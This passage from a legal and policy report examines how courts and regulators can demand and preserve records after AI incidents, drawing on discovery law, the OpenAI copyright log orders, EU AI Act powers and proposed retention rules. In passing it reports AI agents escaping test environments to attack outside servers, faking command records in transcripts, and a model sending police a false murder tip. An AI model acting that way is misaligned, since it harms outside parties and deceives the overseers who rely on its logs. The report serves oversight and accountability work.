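Suppose a hosting company sues an AI developer for $4 million after the developer's agents break into its servers. The developer admits the break-in but denies that anyone on its staff knew beforehand that the agents could get out of their test environment. Proof that someone knew would raise the hosting company's chance of winning from 30% to 80%, which would add $2 million to the expected value of its claim. The proof might be in any of three sets of records.

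| Records | Cost to retrieve and review | Chance that they supply proof the other sets lack | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incident team's folder | $40,000 | 40% | $800,000 |
| Transcripts of the same test from the previous six weeks | $200,000 | 15% | $300,000 |
| An archive of 60,000 older transcripts | $600,000 | 3% | $60,000 |

A court would probably order the developer to produce the folder and the six weeks of transcripts but not the archive, which would cost ten dollars for every dollar of expected benefit. The hosting company's lawyer might try to hide that imbalance by requesting everything at once, since the records together cost $840,000 and have an expected benefit of $1.16 million. A careful judge would consider each set separately, because the folder accounts for more than two-thirds of that benefit and less than a twentieth of the cost.

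Judges almost never have figures like these, and the other factors could change the result. A judge who thought the case important for public safety might order a search of the archive anyway. The result also depends heavily on the 3%. The archive would be worth searching if the chance of finding proof there were above 30%, and only the developer can know whether it is.

### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

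The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and one dispute in the case was over how many ChatGPT conversations OpenAI had to produce. OpenAI stores tens of billions of them. According to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, citing Bloomberg Law, the news organisations asked for a sample of 120 million in July 2025 and accepted OpenAI's counteroffer of 20 million. An earlier, separate order made OpenAI keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted.

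OpenAI removed identifying details from the 20 million conversations. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* reports that it then proposed to search the sample for terms related to the plaintiffs' works and produce only the matches, which would have been far fewer. On November 7, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who supervises discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

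OpenAI asked her to withdraw the order. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), it complained that she had not discussed relevance or proportionality, and said it knew of no court that had ordered "wholesale production of personal information at this scale". OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025), filed on November 24, added that the plaintiffs themselves had admitted that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their infringement claims. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations out of 20 million, which makes the request look highly disproportionate.

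OpenAI lost anyway. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang refused to reconsider because conversations without any of the plaintiffs' material could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. Under US law, that defence depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original work. To judge the harm, it helps to know how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles, and nobody can calculate that rate from the matching conversations alone. If the 2,000 relevant conversations are only one in 10,000, the low rate might even help OpenAI's defence.

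Privacy is not one of the six factors, but judges can treat it as part of the burden and can order safeguards. Wang relied on three: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that limits how the plaintiffs may use the evidence. OpenAI had already incurred much of the cost, because it had finished removing the details. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that Wang wondered why the company had paid to remove them from all 20 million conversations if it never meant to produce them. She suggested that it had either changed its mind or acted for tactical or undisclosed reasons.

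OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, and argued in a second memorandum that Wang had given too little weight to users' privacy. On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld her orders. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes him as finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". This standard is deferential, so his ruling means that the law allowed the balance Wang struck, not necessarily that he thought it was the best one. He also rejected the argument that a court must choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

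A regulator investigating an incident can learn from how the two sides narrowed the request. They first agreed to reduce the number of conversations, which need not change the kinds of conversation in the sample. OpenAI then wanted to select conversations by content, using searches it would run itself. Searches find what the searcher already expects to matter. After the July attack, OpenAI also used searches to choose the first transcripts it gave METR and Redwood Research, and those transcripts left out most of the relevant activity. The privacy objection should also be weaker after an incident because agents' transcripts mostly record the work of software, although the July transcripts did contain stolen credentials.

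### What a regulator must show in the United States

Rule 26 applies once someone files a lawsuit, so an agency that demands records in an investigation does not have to satisfy it. If a company refuses to obey a subpoena, the agency generally has to ask a court to enforce it, and the court applies a test that goes back to three decisions.

In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices and later told them to file detailed reports on their compliance. The producers objected that this was a fishing expedition. The Supreme Court upheld the demand without requiring the Commission to show that anyone had disobeyed. Justice Robert Jackson compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or just to make sure that it is not. An agency's demand is lawful if the inquiry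 is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the Internal Revenue Service wanted to re-examine a company's records for years that it could reopen only if there had been fraud. The taxpayer argued that the agency should first have to show grounds for suspecting fraud. The Supreme Court disagreed. It required the agency to have a legitimate purpose, to request information that might be relevant to that purpose and that it did not already have, and to follow the procedures in the tax code. A court could still refuse to enforce a request meant to harass someone or to put pressure on them in another dispute.

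In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), natural gas producers resisted an investigation into whether they had understated their reserves. The federal appeals court in Washington held that companies must expect some burden and must prove that it is unreasonable if they object. Courts will not narrow a subpoena unless compliance "threatens to unduly disrupt or seriously hinder normal operations of a business". The agency did not need a narrowly focused theory of the case it might bring.

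Under these decisions, an agency could probably obtain the archive in the invented example. The old transcripts are reasonably relevant to whether staff had warning, the request is definite, and spending $600,000 would not disrupt a frontier developer's business. The court would not need to decide whether the chance of finding proof was 3% or 30%.

There are good reasons for this leniency. A document's value depends on the question it would help to answer. In a lawsuit, that question comes from the plaintiff's complaint, but an agency starting an investigation doesn't yet know whether it has a complaint to make. The agency also benefits from searches that find nothing, because it learns something about whether the developer can keep operating safely, whereas a plaintiff who spends months on an archive and finds no proof has wasted the effort. And the possible benefit to the public may be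 much larger than any sum in dispute between two companies. If finding the proof would prevent $100 million of harm, a 0.6% chance of finding it would be enough to justify the $600,000.

The leniency also lets an agency that dislikes a company make it spend a great deal of money and reveal its trade secrets without ever accusing it of anything. *Powell* offers some protection, but the company has to prove a bad motive, and most of the evidence of motive is inside the agency. Developers could reasonably ask that agencies record their purpose before issuing a demand, which would be little work for an honest agency.

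### A British test case

The UK High Court reached a similar result in October 2026, although here proportionality was directly at issue. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had used the Online Safety Act 2023 to order Meta, TikTok and X to provide data on content moderation. The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog* reports that X called this the most burdensome request it had received from a regulator and estimated the cost at millions of pounds. According to LBC's *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*, the judges accepted Ofcom's evidence about the importance of its objective and held that the companies had not sufficiently explained why the demands were onerous. Rebel News' *Ofcom need not name a 'specific task' to demand platform data* quotes the passage in which the judges rejected the argument that Ofcom must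 have "a specific task" in mind before it requests data.

Another of the companies' arguments could easily reappear in AI regulation. The Act separately requires platforms to publish transparency reports and limits what those reports must contain. The companies said that Ofcom was getting around those limits by using its general power to demand information. The court accepted that a regulator may not do this. But as Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains, the court found that the two powers had different purposes, because the reports inform the public, whereas Ofcom wanted the data for its own use.

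An AI developer might similarly argue that a regulator may not demand the underlying records because the legislature required only a short incident report. The regulator would probably reply that the report alerts it to the incident and the demand lets it investigate. Legislators could avoid the dispute by stating in the law that reporting duties do not limit regulators' demands for information.

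### Information requests in the European Union

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request the documentation that the Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to keep, and any additional information necessary to assess whether they comply. The Commission's AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue". A formal request must then state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The provider must answer, and Article 101, as enacted in 2024, allows a fine for failing to do so of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million.

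Courts have yet to interpret Article 91. They will probably look to competition law, where the Commission has a very similar power that companies have challenged for years. There, a request must be necessary and proportionate, and the Commission must give reasons so that the company and the courts can check whether it is.

The leading decision on those reasons is *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (C-247/14 P). The Commission suspected several cement makers of anticompetitive agreements and in March 2011 ordered HeidelbergCement to answer a very long questionnaire. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the order in 2016 because the reasons were too short, vague and generic. HeidelbergCement could not tell from them which products and conduct the Commission suspected, so it could not judge whether all those questions were necessary. The Commission can describe its suspicions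 loosely early in an investigation, when it knows little, but the Court expected more detail here because the Commission had been collecting evidence for more than two years by March 2011.

A regulator can therefore meet its duty to give reasons most easily when it knows least. If the Commission had written to OpenAI in late July 2026, a short description of the attack and of the safety duties it suspected OpenAI of breaching might have been enough. After a year of interviews and document requests, the Commission would have to be much more precise.

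*Meta v Commission* (T-451/20) concerned requests based on search terms. In March 2019 the Commission asked Meta for categories of internal documents on its use of data and received only a handful. It therefore demanded every document from certain employees that contained particular words. Alessi recounts in *T-451/20* (2026), a set of lecture slides, that the two sides negotiated over the search terms for months and that the Commission cut the number of employees from 58 to three. Meta still handed over almost a million documents. The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission over request to hand over* (2023) lists "big question", "for free" and "shut down" among the remaining terms, and reports that Meta faced a possible fine of €8 million a day.

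The General Court, which hears such cases first, dismissed Meta's challenge in May 2023. It held that the Commission need not justify each search term, as long as it could reasonably suppose, at the time of the request, that the information might help it determine whether the suspected infringement had occurred. The court also considered only the specific search terms that Meta had challenged, so Meta could not win by showing that the request as a whole produced mostly irrelevant material.

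An earlier court order had set up a virtual data room for sensitive personal documents unconnected with Meta's business. A few Commission officials could read the documents there in the presence of Meta's lawyers before deciding which to add to the file. The General Court found this sufficient to protect employees' privacy.

Meta appealed, arguing in the summary of its case on EUR-Lex that the vast majority of documents captured by such broad terms were bound to be irrelevant. At the hearing, it accused investigators of "draining an ocean to catch a fish" (Crofts, 2025, *Meta asks EU's top court to overturn ‘aberrant’ info demands*). In February 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, who advises the Court of Justice, took the view that necessity and proportionality do not depend on purely quantitative criteria, and recommended dismissing the appeals (Court of Justice of the European Union,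 2026, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms*). His opinion does not bind the court, which does not appear to have ruled yet.

Judges in New York and Luxembourg both rejected the argument that a request is excessive because most of the documents it captures are irrelevant. Even if few of the documents are relevant, those few may be important, and a narrower search might have missed them.

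The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. Within the month, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The questions concern cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it had left out some providers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them.

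The Commission is likely to talk most with the developers of the most advanced models, and a company that answers in informal dialogue has no stated question or deadline to comply with. The Commission understandably did not want to ask the same questions twice, but it would be safer to end such a dialogue with a short formal request that the provider confirm its answers. Article 91 may also cover less than the Commission would like after an incident such as the July attack. Because the Act excludes research prototypes, a developer could argue that records about a prototype are not necessary to assess the developer's compliance.

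### Estimating the value of unseen records

Rule 26 requires somebody to estimate the likely benefit of documents that neither the requesting party nor the judge has read. The developer can read them, or at least find out what they are, but it gains if the estimated cost of producing them is high and the estimated benefit is low. The committee that drafted the 2006 rule on inaccessible sources acknowledged in its note that the court and the parties may know little about what a source contains, whether it is relevant or how valuable it may be.

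One response is to make the company prove what only it can know. The High Court did this in the Ofcom case, accepting the demands because the companies had not explained the burden well enough. This works for costs, which a company can document with invoices and staff hours, but not for benefits. A developer can prove that an archive contains nothing of value only by searching it, which is the expense it is trying to avoid.

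The committee itself suggested taking a sample. *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003) is the best-known example. Laura Zubulake was suing the bank UBS for sex discrimination and wanted emails that survived only on 77 backup tapes. Judge Shira Scheindlin had UBS restore five tapes that Zubulake chose, and they contained about 600 relevant emails. Basing her estimates on this sample, the judge ordered UBS to restore the other 72 tapes, at an expected cost of about $166,000, and made Zubulake pay a quarter of it.

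Sampling is good at measuring how common something is. Roughly 7% of the transcripts from the July attack contained faked command records. A random sample of 50 would have had a 97% chance of including at least one of those transcripts, so a regulator that could recognise the fakes could have discovered the practice by reading only a small number of transcripts.

Random sampling is much worse at finding something rare. Suppose the developer in the invented lawsuit reviews 300 of its 60,000 archived transcripts, chosen at random, at a cost of $3,000. If none is relevant, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the archive is relevant. But 1% of the archive is 600 transcripts, and if the proof is in a single transcript, the sample has a one in 200 chance of including it. After an incident, the most important record may be one message in which an employee decides to let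 a test continue, and random sampling will almost certainly miss it.

The sample also has to come from a complete set of records. If a developer leaves some out, even by accident, a random sample of the rest reveals nothing about them. METR and Redwood Research tested whether the transcripts were complete by drawing 100 messages from a separate record, the agents' message board, and looking for the transcript behind each one. A regulator could require such a test before it accepts any sample of the records.

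Another option is for a neutral expert to examine all the records and pass on only the relevant ones. In *Playboy Enterprises v. Welles* (1999), a federal court in California appointed a computer specialist to copy the defendant's hard drive and recover deleted emails. The defendant's lawyer could then review the emails and hand over the relevant ones, so the other side never searched the drive itself. An expert can find a single important message that a sample would miss, and a developer has less reason to worry about its trade secrets.

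Experts on AI incidents are harder to find. They must understand how agents behave, have the computing power to read millions of words of transcripts, and be independent of a small industry. METR comes close, but it worked on terms it had agreed with OpenAI. An expert appointed by a court or regulator should be able to search without asking permission. Someone other than the developer should set the scope and pay, perhaps from a fee on all frontier developers. The virtual data room in the Meta case protected privacy in a similar way, but the readers were the Commission's own investigators, so no neutral expert gave an opinion on what was necessary.

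Judges can also order production in stages, starting with the records that are cheapest to produce and most likely to be useful. In the invented lawsuit, the developer would hand over the incident team's folder first. If it contained a message that read "this looks like what happened in March", the judge might raise the estimated chance of finding proof in the archive from 3% to 40%, above the 30% needed to justify the cost of a search. If the folder contained no sign of earlier trouble, the judge could stop there and save $800,000.

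Producing records in stages works only if the early records refer to the later ones. A developer that chooses what to produce first can, even in good faith, choose records that don't reveal what else exists. OpenAI's first batch of transcripts concerned the intrusion, and the investigators needed the message board to see how much was missing. A regulator should therefore choose the first records itself and include some that refer to others, such as the incident team's messages or an index of logs.

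Producing evidence in stages also takes time. METR waited about two weeks for a fuller set of transcripts, but in litigation each round can last months. Agents' logs are large and companies routinely delete them, so an archive that a judge leaves out of the first round may no longer exist by the time other evidence shows that it matters.

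## The duty to keep records

Companies routinely delete records, usually for good reasons. Storage costs money, old data attracts thieves, and privacy law discourages companies from keeping personal information longer than they need it. A developer that wipes its logs after 30 days does nothing wrong unless the law requires it to keep them. In the United States, that duty usually begins with the prospect of a lawsuit, though a statute can also require a company to keep particular records from the outset. When the duty begins matters after an AI incident, because months may pass before anyone realises there is something to investigate.

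### When a lawsuit is in prospect

A party to a US lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence from the time it reasonably anticipates the case, which can be long before anyone files it. The best-known statement of this rule comes from a 2003 decision in Laura Zubulake's case against UBS, known as *Zubulake IV*. Zubulake complained to the federal agency for employment discrimination in August 2001. Judge Scheindlin held that UBS's duty had begun in April, because by then almost everyone who worked with Zubulake thought she might sue. Colleagues had started to label emails about her as confidential exchanges with lawyers, although no lawyer was involved, and her supervisor later testified that a lawsuit had been in the back of his mind. Scheindlin added that a company does not normally have this duty just because one or two employees think someone might sue.

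Under this test, OpenAI's duty had almost certainly begun by July 20, 2026, when it learned that its agents had broken into another company. It is much less clear whether the duty had begun during the earlier episodes. When responders traced odd traffic to a test on June 27, or found on July 5 that something had taken over an internal server, they knew of no outside victim who might sue. OpenAI could therefore have argued that it was still free to delete the records of those episodes, even though those records later became the best evidence of whether it had been warned.

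Ralph Losey, a lawyer who specialises in electronic evidence, argues in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* that developers have less excuse now. He says the July attack put the whole industry on notice that agents can escape a test and attack real systems. A court might accept that argument for an escape that reaches an outside company, but it would be weak for one that harms nobody, because there is still no likely plaintiff.

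### What a litigation hold involves

Once the duty begins, the company must suspend its routine deletion and put a litigation hold in place. Scheindlin described much of the procedure in *Zubulake IV* and in a further decision in 2004. It usually goes as follows:

1. A lawyer works out what the dispute is likely to concern and which period it covers.
2. The lawyer identifies the "key players", the people most likely to have relevant records, and the systems that hold the rest.
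3. Technical staff switch off automatic deletion for those people and systems.
4. The lawyer tells the key players in writing what to keep, and repeats the instruction from time to time.
5. Technical staff copy anything at immediate risk, such as the laptop of an employee who is leaving.
6. The lawyer checks that everyone is complying, and lifts the hold when the dispute is over.

This procedure was developed for people and their email. At an AI developer, most of the evidence is in automated systems that overwrite it on a timer, so a letter to staff won't preserve it until an engineer changes the timer. Losey warns that a company may otherwise find that its most important witness was "an ephemeral system whose memory expired on schedule". The security team also has to be told of the hold before it rebuilds any compromised server.

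He would also have companies preserve any work AI did to reconstruct the attack. Anyone checking how GPT-5.6 Sol read the July transcripts for METR and Redwood Research would need the transcripts, the instructions given to the model, and its answers.

### Reasonable steps and proportionality

Judge Scheindlin ruled in *Zubulake IV* that a company facing a lawsuit need not keep "every shred of paper" and every backup tape, reasoning that such a rule would cripple large companies, which are nearly always involved in some lawsuit. UBS, the defendant, could generally go on recycling its disaster recovery tapes, but it had to save any tapes it knew held the key players' documents if those documents weren't available elsewhere.

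The committee that drafts the federal rules took the same view in 2015. In its note to Rule 37(e), which deals with lost electronic records, it wrote that reasonable steps are enough and that the rule "does not call for perfection". Companies hold too much data in too many places for anyone to guarantee that nothing will disappear. The committee also made proportionality part of what counts as reasonable, so a company may choose a cheaper way of preserving information if it is substantially as effective as a more expensive one.

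The company still has to let somebody test its claims about the records' value. In *Pippins v. KPMG*, former employees of the accounting firm sued for unpaid overtime. KPMG was storing the hard drives of more than 2,500 people who had left, which it said cost over $1.5 million, and asked to keep only a random sample of 100. It would not let the plaintiffs examine even a few drives. In 2012 a federal judge in New York refused KPMG's request because nobody could call the drives worthless without knowing what was on them.

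Proportionality should allow courts and regulators to make developers keep many more records than they must produce, since keeping a record is usually far cheaper than reading it. In the invented lawsuit between a hosting company and an AI developer, retrieving and reviewing the archive of 60,000 transcripts would cost $600,000. If each transcript takes up 20 megabytes, storing the archive would cost about $290 a year at ordinary cloud prices. A judge could sensibly refuse to order the review but still order the developer to keep the archive.

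Keeping too few records is also harder to correct than keeping too many. A company that keeps too many wastes some money but can delete the surplus later, while evidence it didn't keep may be impossible to recover. Running the test again is a poor substitute. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a federal workshop in May 2026 identified the same problem.

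Personal data is the main exception. If thieves steal private conversations that a company would otherwise have deleted, the company cannot undo the harm by deleting its own copy.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A court had to weigh that danger in 2025, in the copyright case that later led to the dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI normally removed a conversation from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. The news organisations suing OpenAI said this was destroying evidence. They suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around newspapers' paywalls were especially likely to delete their conversations, which would make the remaining ones misleading.

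Judge Wang had asked OpenAI in January whether it could separate or anonymise the deleted conversations, and she was not satisfied with its answer. On May 13 she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. The order applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI said the plaintiffs' theory about paywalls was speculation and objected that the order made it break its promises to hundreds of millions of users. The order covered the free and paid consumer versions of ChatGPT and most business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It exempted customers with the Enterprise and Edu versions, and those whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data at all. OpenAI kept the saved conversations in a separate system that only a small legal and security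 team could open. One user who asked to join the case called the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang rejected that description because the order only required a private company to keep data for a lawsuit.

The conflict with deletion rights was more serious in Europe. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, except where it is needed for legal claims. It is unclear how far that exception covers a claim in an American court unconnected to the user. Article 48 also restricts when foreign court orders for personal data can be recognised in Europe. OpenAI therefore risked breaching European law if it obeyed the order and American law if it did not.

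Judge Stein upheld the order in June. In October, Wang approved an agreement that released OpenAI from saving data deleted after September 26, about four and a half months after she had imposed the duty. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving conversations from certain accounts that the news organisations had identified.

Users' privacy came up again in Stein's January 2026 ruling on the 20 million conversations. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that the court acknowledged users' "sincere" interest in privacy. But Stein distinguished users from people whose phones have been tapped, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. That is a weak reason to keep a conversation the user has since deleted.

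OpenAI and the news organisations suing it are still arguing about what records it kept. The news organisations have asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs, among other things, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI replied on August 14, 2026, that it had not violated a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

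Wang had good reason to act quickly, since more evidence was permanently lost each day. But the order was probably much broader than the plaintiffs needed. They wanted to know how often deleted conversations reproduced news articles, which can be estimated from a random sample. If one in 10,000 did, a sample of 10 million deleted conversations would contain about 1,000 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 6% of its true value, and OpenAI could have deleted the rest on schedule. Sampling is less suitable after an AI incident, because the investigation may depend on a single message that a sample could easily miss.

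### Duties that arise before any dispute

A statute can require a company to keep records whether or not anyone is likely to sue. Under US aviation rules, for example, an accident obliges the aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and the maintenance records as far as possible until federal investigators take custody of them or release them.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 takes a similar approach to hacking. An organisation that must report an attack must also preserve the relevant data. Under the rule that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed in 2024, this data would include log entries and forensic copies of computers, and the organisation would have to keep it for at least two years after its latest required report. This duty falls on organisations that suffer attacks, so it would not generally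 reach a developer whose agents had attacked somebody else.

Frontier AI law has nothing as direct, but the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice comes closest. Signatories must keep documentation of all relevant information they gather for incident reporting for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. They must keep more general documentation, such as descriptions of a model's design, tests and safeguards, for ten years after the model goes on the market.

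The Commission could argue that "all relevant information" includes the transcripts a developer collects while investigating. The developer could reply that "documentation" means its written account. The Code's list of what to report supports the developer's reading, because it requires only a description of the material that shows the model's involvement. Neither reading would cover a transcript the developer never gathered.

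California's SB 53 lets developers redact parts of the safety documents they publish, for example to protect trade secrets, but requires them to keep the unredacted text for five years. The rule preserves what developers wrote about their precautions and does not cover incident records.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. The governor's amendments appear to have replaced this with California's narrower rule. Illinois's SB 315 takes the same approach and appears to add nothing on incident evidence.

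None of these four instruments expressly requires a developer to keep the raw evidence of an incident, such as agents' transcripts, server logs or model weights. Unless a lawsuit or an investigation was expected, a developer could file its incident report in California and delete the underlying records the next day.

### The federal practices of October 2026

The US government has come closer to addressing this gap in voluntary guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA on October 16, 2026, sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI, because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use that term, as ExecutiveGov reports.

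The agencies say a control incident occurs when agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise either the limits their operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and the incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. The takeover of OpenAI's internal server would clearly qualify, although the state laws would probably not have required OpenAI to report it. It is less clear whether the false murder tip from Anthropic's model would qualify. Anthropic presumably never wanted the model to mislead the police, but it had told the model to invent tasks on web pages and carry them out.

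The agencies define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. This is broader than the definition in the AI Incident Reporting Act, which excludes events that the developer's own precautions stopped.

An action counts as instructed, and so falls outside the definition, if an attacker caused it by feeding the agent malicious text or by tampering with the model beforehand. That is a reasonable way to classify incidents, but developers cannot use it to decide which records to keep, because investigators may need the logs to find out whether there was an attacker.

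According to a summary in the National Law Review, the agencies' fifth practice is that developers should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs complete enough to reconstruct what agents did, which tools they used and how they reasoned. They should also preserve model weights, intermediate versions of the model, the environments agents ran in, network logs and blocked actions, to the extent needed to investigate the incident.

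Logs like these would have included the times missing from the July transcripts, and could have made the agents' faked command records easier to detect. The agencies also recommend having people verify the key facts and having models from a different family cross-check them.

"To the extent necessary to investigate" is a proportionality limit, which is sensible for bulky records. But the developer is the first to decide what is necessary, and that depends on the question being investigated. Investigators need network logs, and perhaps a copy of the test environment, to learn how agents left it. If they also want to know whether managers ignored a warning, they need staff messages and the records of earlier tests. A developer interested only in the technical failure could delete those messages and test records in good faith.

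The practices are voluntary, but they have one advantage over the EU Code, whose rules may not cover research prototypes. CISA said the practices were aimed particularly at unreleased agents that developers are running with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An article in the National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. If they do, a developer that ignored them could struggle to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve evidence. NIST is also considering more detailed guidance on logs and forensic evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

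### What it would cost to keep the evidence

An estimate of storage costs shows where proportionality matters. Suppose a developer has an incident on roughly the scale of the July attack, with 50,000 agent runs on two models, and pays $20 per terabyte per month for storage, or $240 a year, which is close to what large cloud companies have charged for ordinary storage. The number of messages comes from the METR and Redwood investigation, and the number of log entries comes from Losey, who reports that OpenAI's investigation involved more than seven billion. The other quantities and sizes are assumptions.

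| Evidence | Assumed quantity and size | Total (terabytes) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 70,000 at 10 kilobytes | 0.0007 | Under $1 |
| Transcripts, with commands and reasoning | 50,000 at 20 megabytes | 1 | $240 |
| System logs | 7 billion entries at 1 kilobyte | 7 | $1,680 |
| Final weights of the two models | 2 trillion parameters each, at 2 bytes | 8 | $1,920 |
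| Copies of compromised servers | 200 at 2 terabytes | 400 | $96,000 |
| Full copies of the agents' environments | 50,000 at 50 gigabytes | 2,500 | $600,000 |
| Training checkpoints | One an hour for 30 days, at 28 terabytes | 20,160 | $4.8 million |

A checkpoint is a snapshot from which a developer can resume training. It is much larger than the weights alone because it also includes the training process's working data. In this case, the full checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter.

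Keeping everything in the table would cost about $5.5 million a year. The messages, transcripts and logs account for only $1,920 of that, less than 0.05%, yet a regulator could answer most of its first questions from them. If the transcripts and logs were ten times larger than assumed, they would still cost less than $20,000.

A frontier developer could afford to keep everything after a single incident, especially as slow archival storage can cost a twentieth as much. But it has to save records before it knows which runs will matter. If it ran 1,000 tests of this size a year and kept the records of each for a year, storing the messages, transcripts and logs would cost $1.9 million annually, while storing everything would cost $5.5 billion.

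The developer could keep cheaper substitutes for the bulkiest items. Most of the agents' environments start as identical copies, so the developer could keep one original and the changes each agent made. At one gigabyte of changes per agent, this would cost $12,000 a year instead of $600,000. Saving one set of weights a day, rather than a full checkpoint every hour, would cut the cost from $4.8 million to about $29,000. Investigators could still see how the model's behaviour changed from day to day, but could not resume its training exactly.

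These figures leave out staff time and security. A thief could steal any additional copy of a model's weights, and the July transcripts contained stolen credentials. Copying a two-terabyte server at one gigabyte per second also takes about 33 minutes, so in an emergency the security team should disconnect the server first and copy it before wiping it.

### A tiered retention rule

The rules for each kind of record should probably depend on how much it costs to keep. A developer should keep the messages, transcripts and system logs of every training or test run in which agents use tools, even if nothing seems to have gone wrong. It should also keep the settings of each run, which take up almost no space.

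Twelve months would be a reasonable minimum for keeping records, because developers have been slow to notice incidents and tell those affected. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, reports that Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false murder tip, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took roughly four months to confirm one by its Gemini model. Anthropic's visa applications began in May, and the company found them in late September. A 30-day deletion schedule could have destroyed the evidence in each case.

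Once a developer discovers a control incident or near miss, it should keep the messages, transcripts and logs for five years, to match the EU Code. It should also keep the weights, copies of affected servers, changes to the agents' environments and daily versions of the model until the regulator allows their deletion. In the example, keeping all of this would cost about $141,000 a year. The duty should also cover messages of the staff who handled the incident and records of earlier runs that showed similar behaviour.

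If a developer still has full environments and hourly checkpoints when it discovers the incident, it should keep them for 30 days after notifying the regulator and send the regulator a list of what it holds. Without the list, the regulator could not object to the deletion of records it did not know existed. Thirty days of storage would cost about $450,000. The developer could then delete whatever the regulator had not asked it to keep.

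Customers' conversations need a separate rule because they contain far more personal information. A developer could keep a small random sample and save other conversations only when they are connected to an incident.

A retention rule also has to state what developers must record. OpenAI could not give its investigators the times of individual agent actions from July, and keeping the transcripts for five years would not have helped, because they did not contain those times.

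## Lost records: accident, carelessness and intent

Companies sometimes lose records they had a duty to keep. For example, an engineer might wipe the wrong disk, or a deletion schedule might keep running because nobody told the storage team about a lawsuit. Under US law, the consequences depend on the type of proceeding. Federal courts in civil lawsuits reserve their most severe sanctions for a party that meant to keep the evidence from its opponent, but in trade investigations the government can draw inferences against a company that was merely careless.

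### How Rule 37(e) works

A judge applies Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic records, by asking a series of questions:

1. Did the party have to keep the data because it was in a lawsuit or should have expected one? If not, the rule provides no remedy.
2. Did the party take reasonable steps to keep the data? If so, the rule provides no remedy, even though the data is gone.
3. Can the party restore the data, or can its opponent get equivalent information elsewhere? If so, the rule provides no remedy.
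4. Did the party intend to deprive its opponent of the data's use in the lawsuit? If so, the judge may presume that the data was unfavourable to the party that lost it, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, dismiss the party's claims, or enter judgment against it.
5. If the party had no such intent, did the loss damage the opponent's case? If so, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". If not, the rule provides no remedy.

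Joseph explains in *Rule 37(e)* (2015) that the test of reasonable steps is objective. A company that took reasonable steps is safe whatever its motives, and good faith does not excuse a company that failed to take them.

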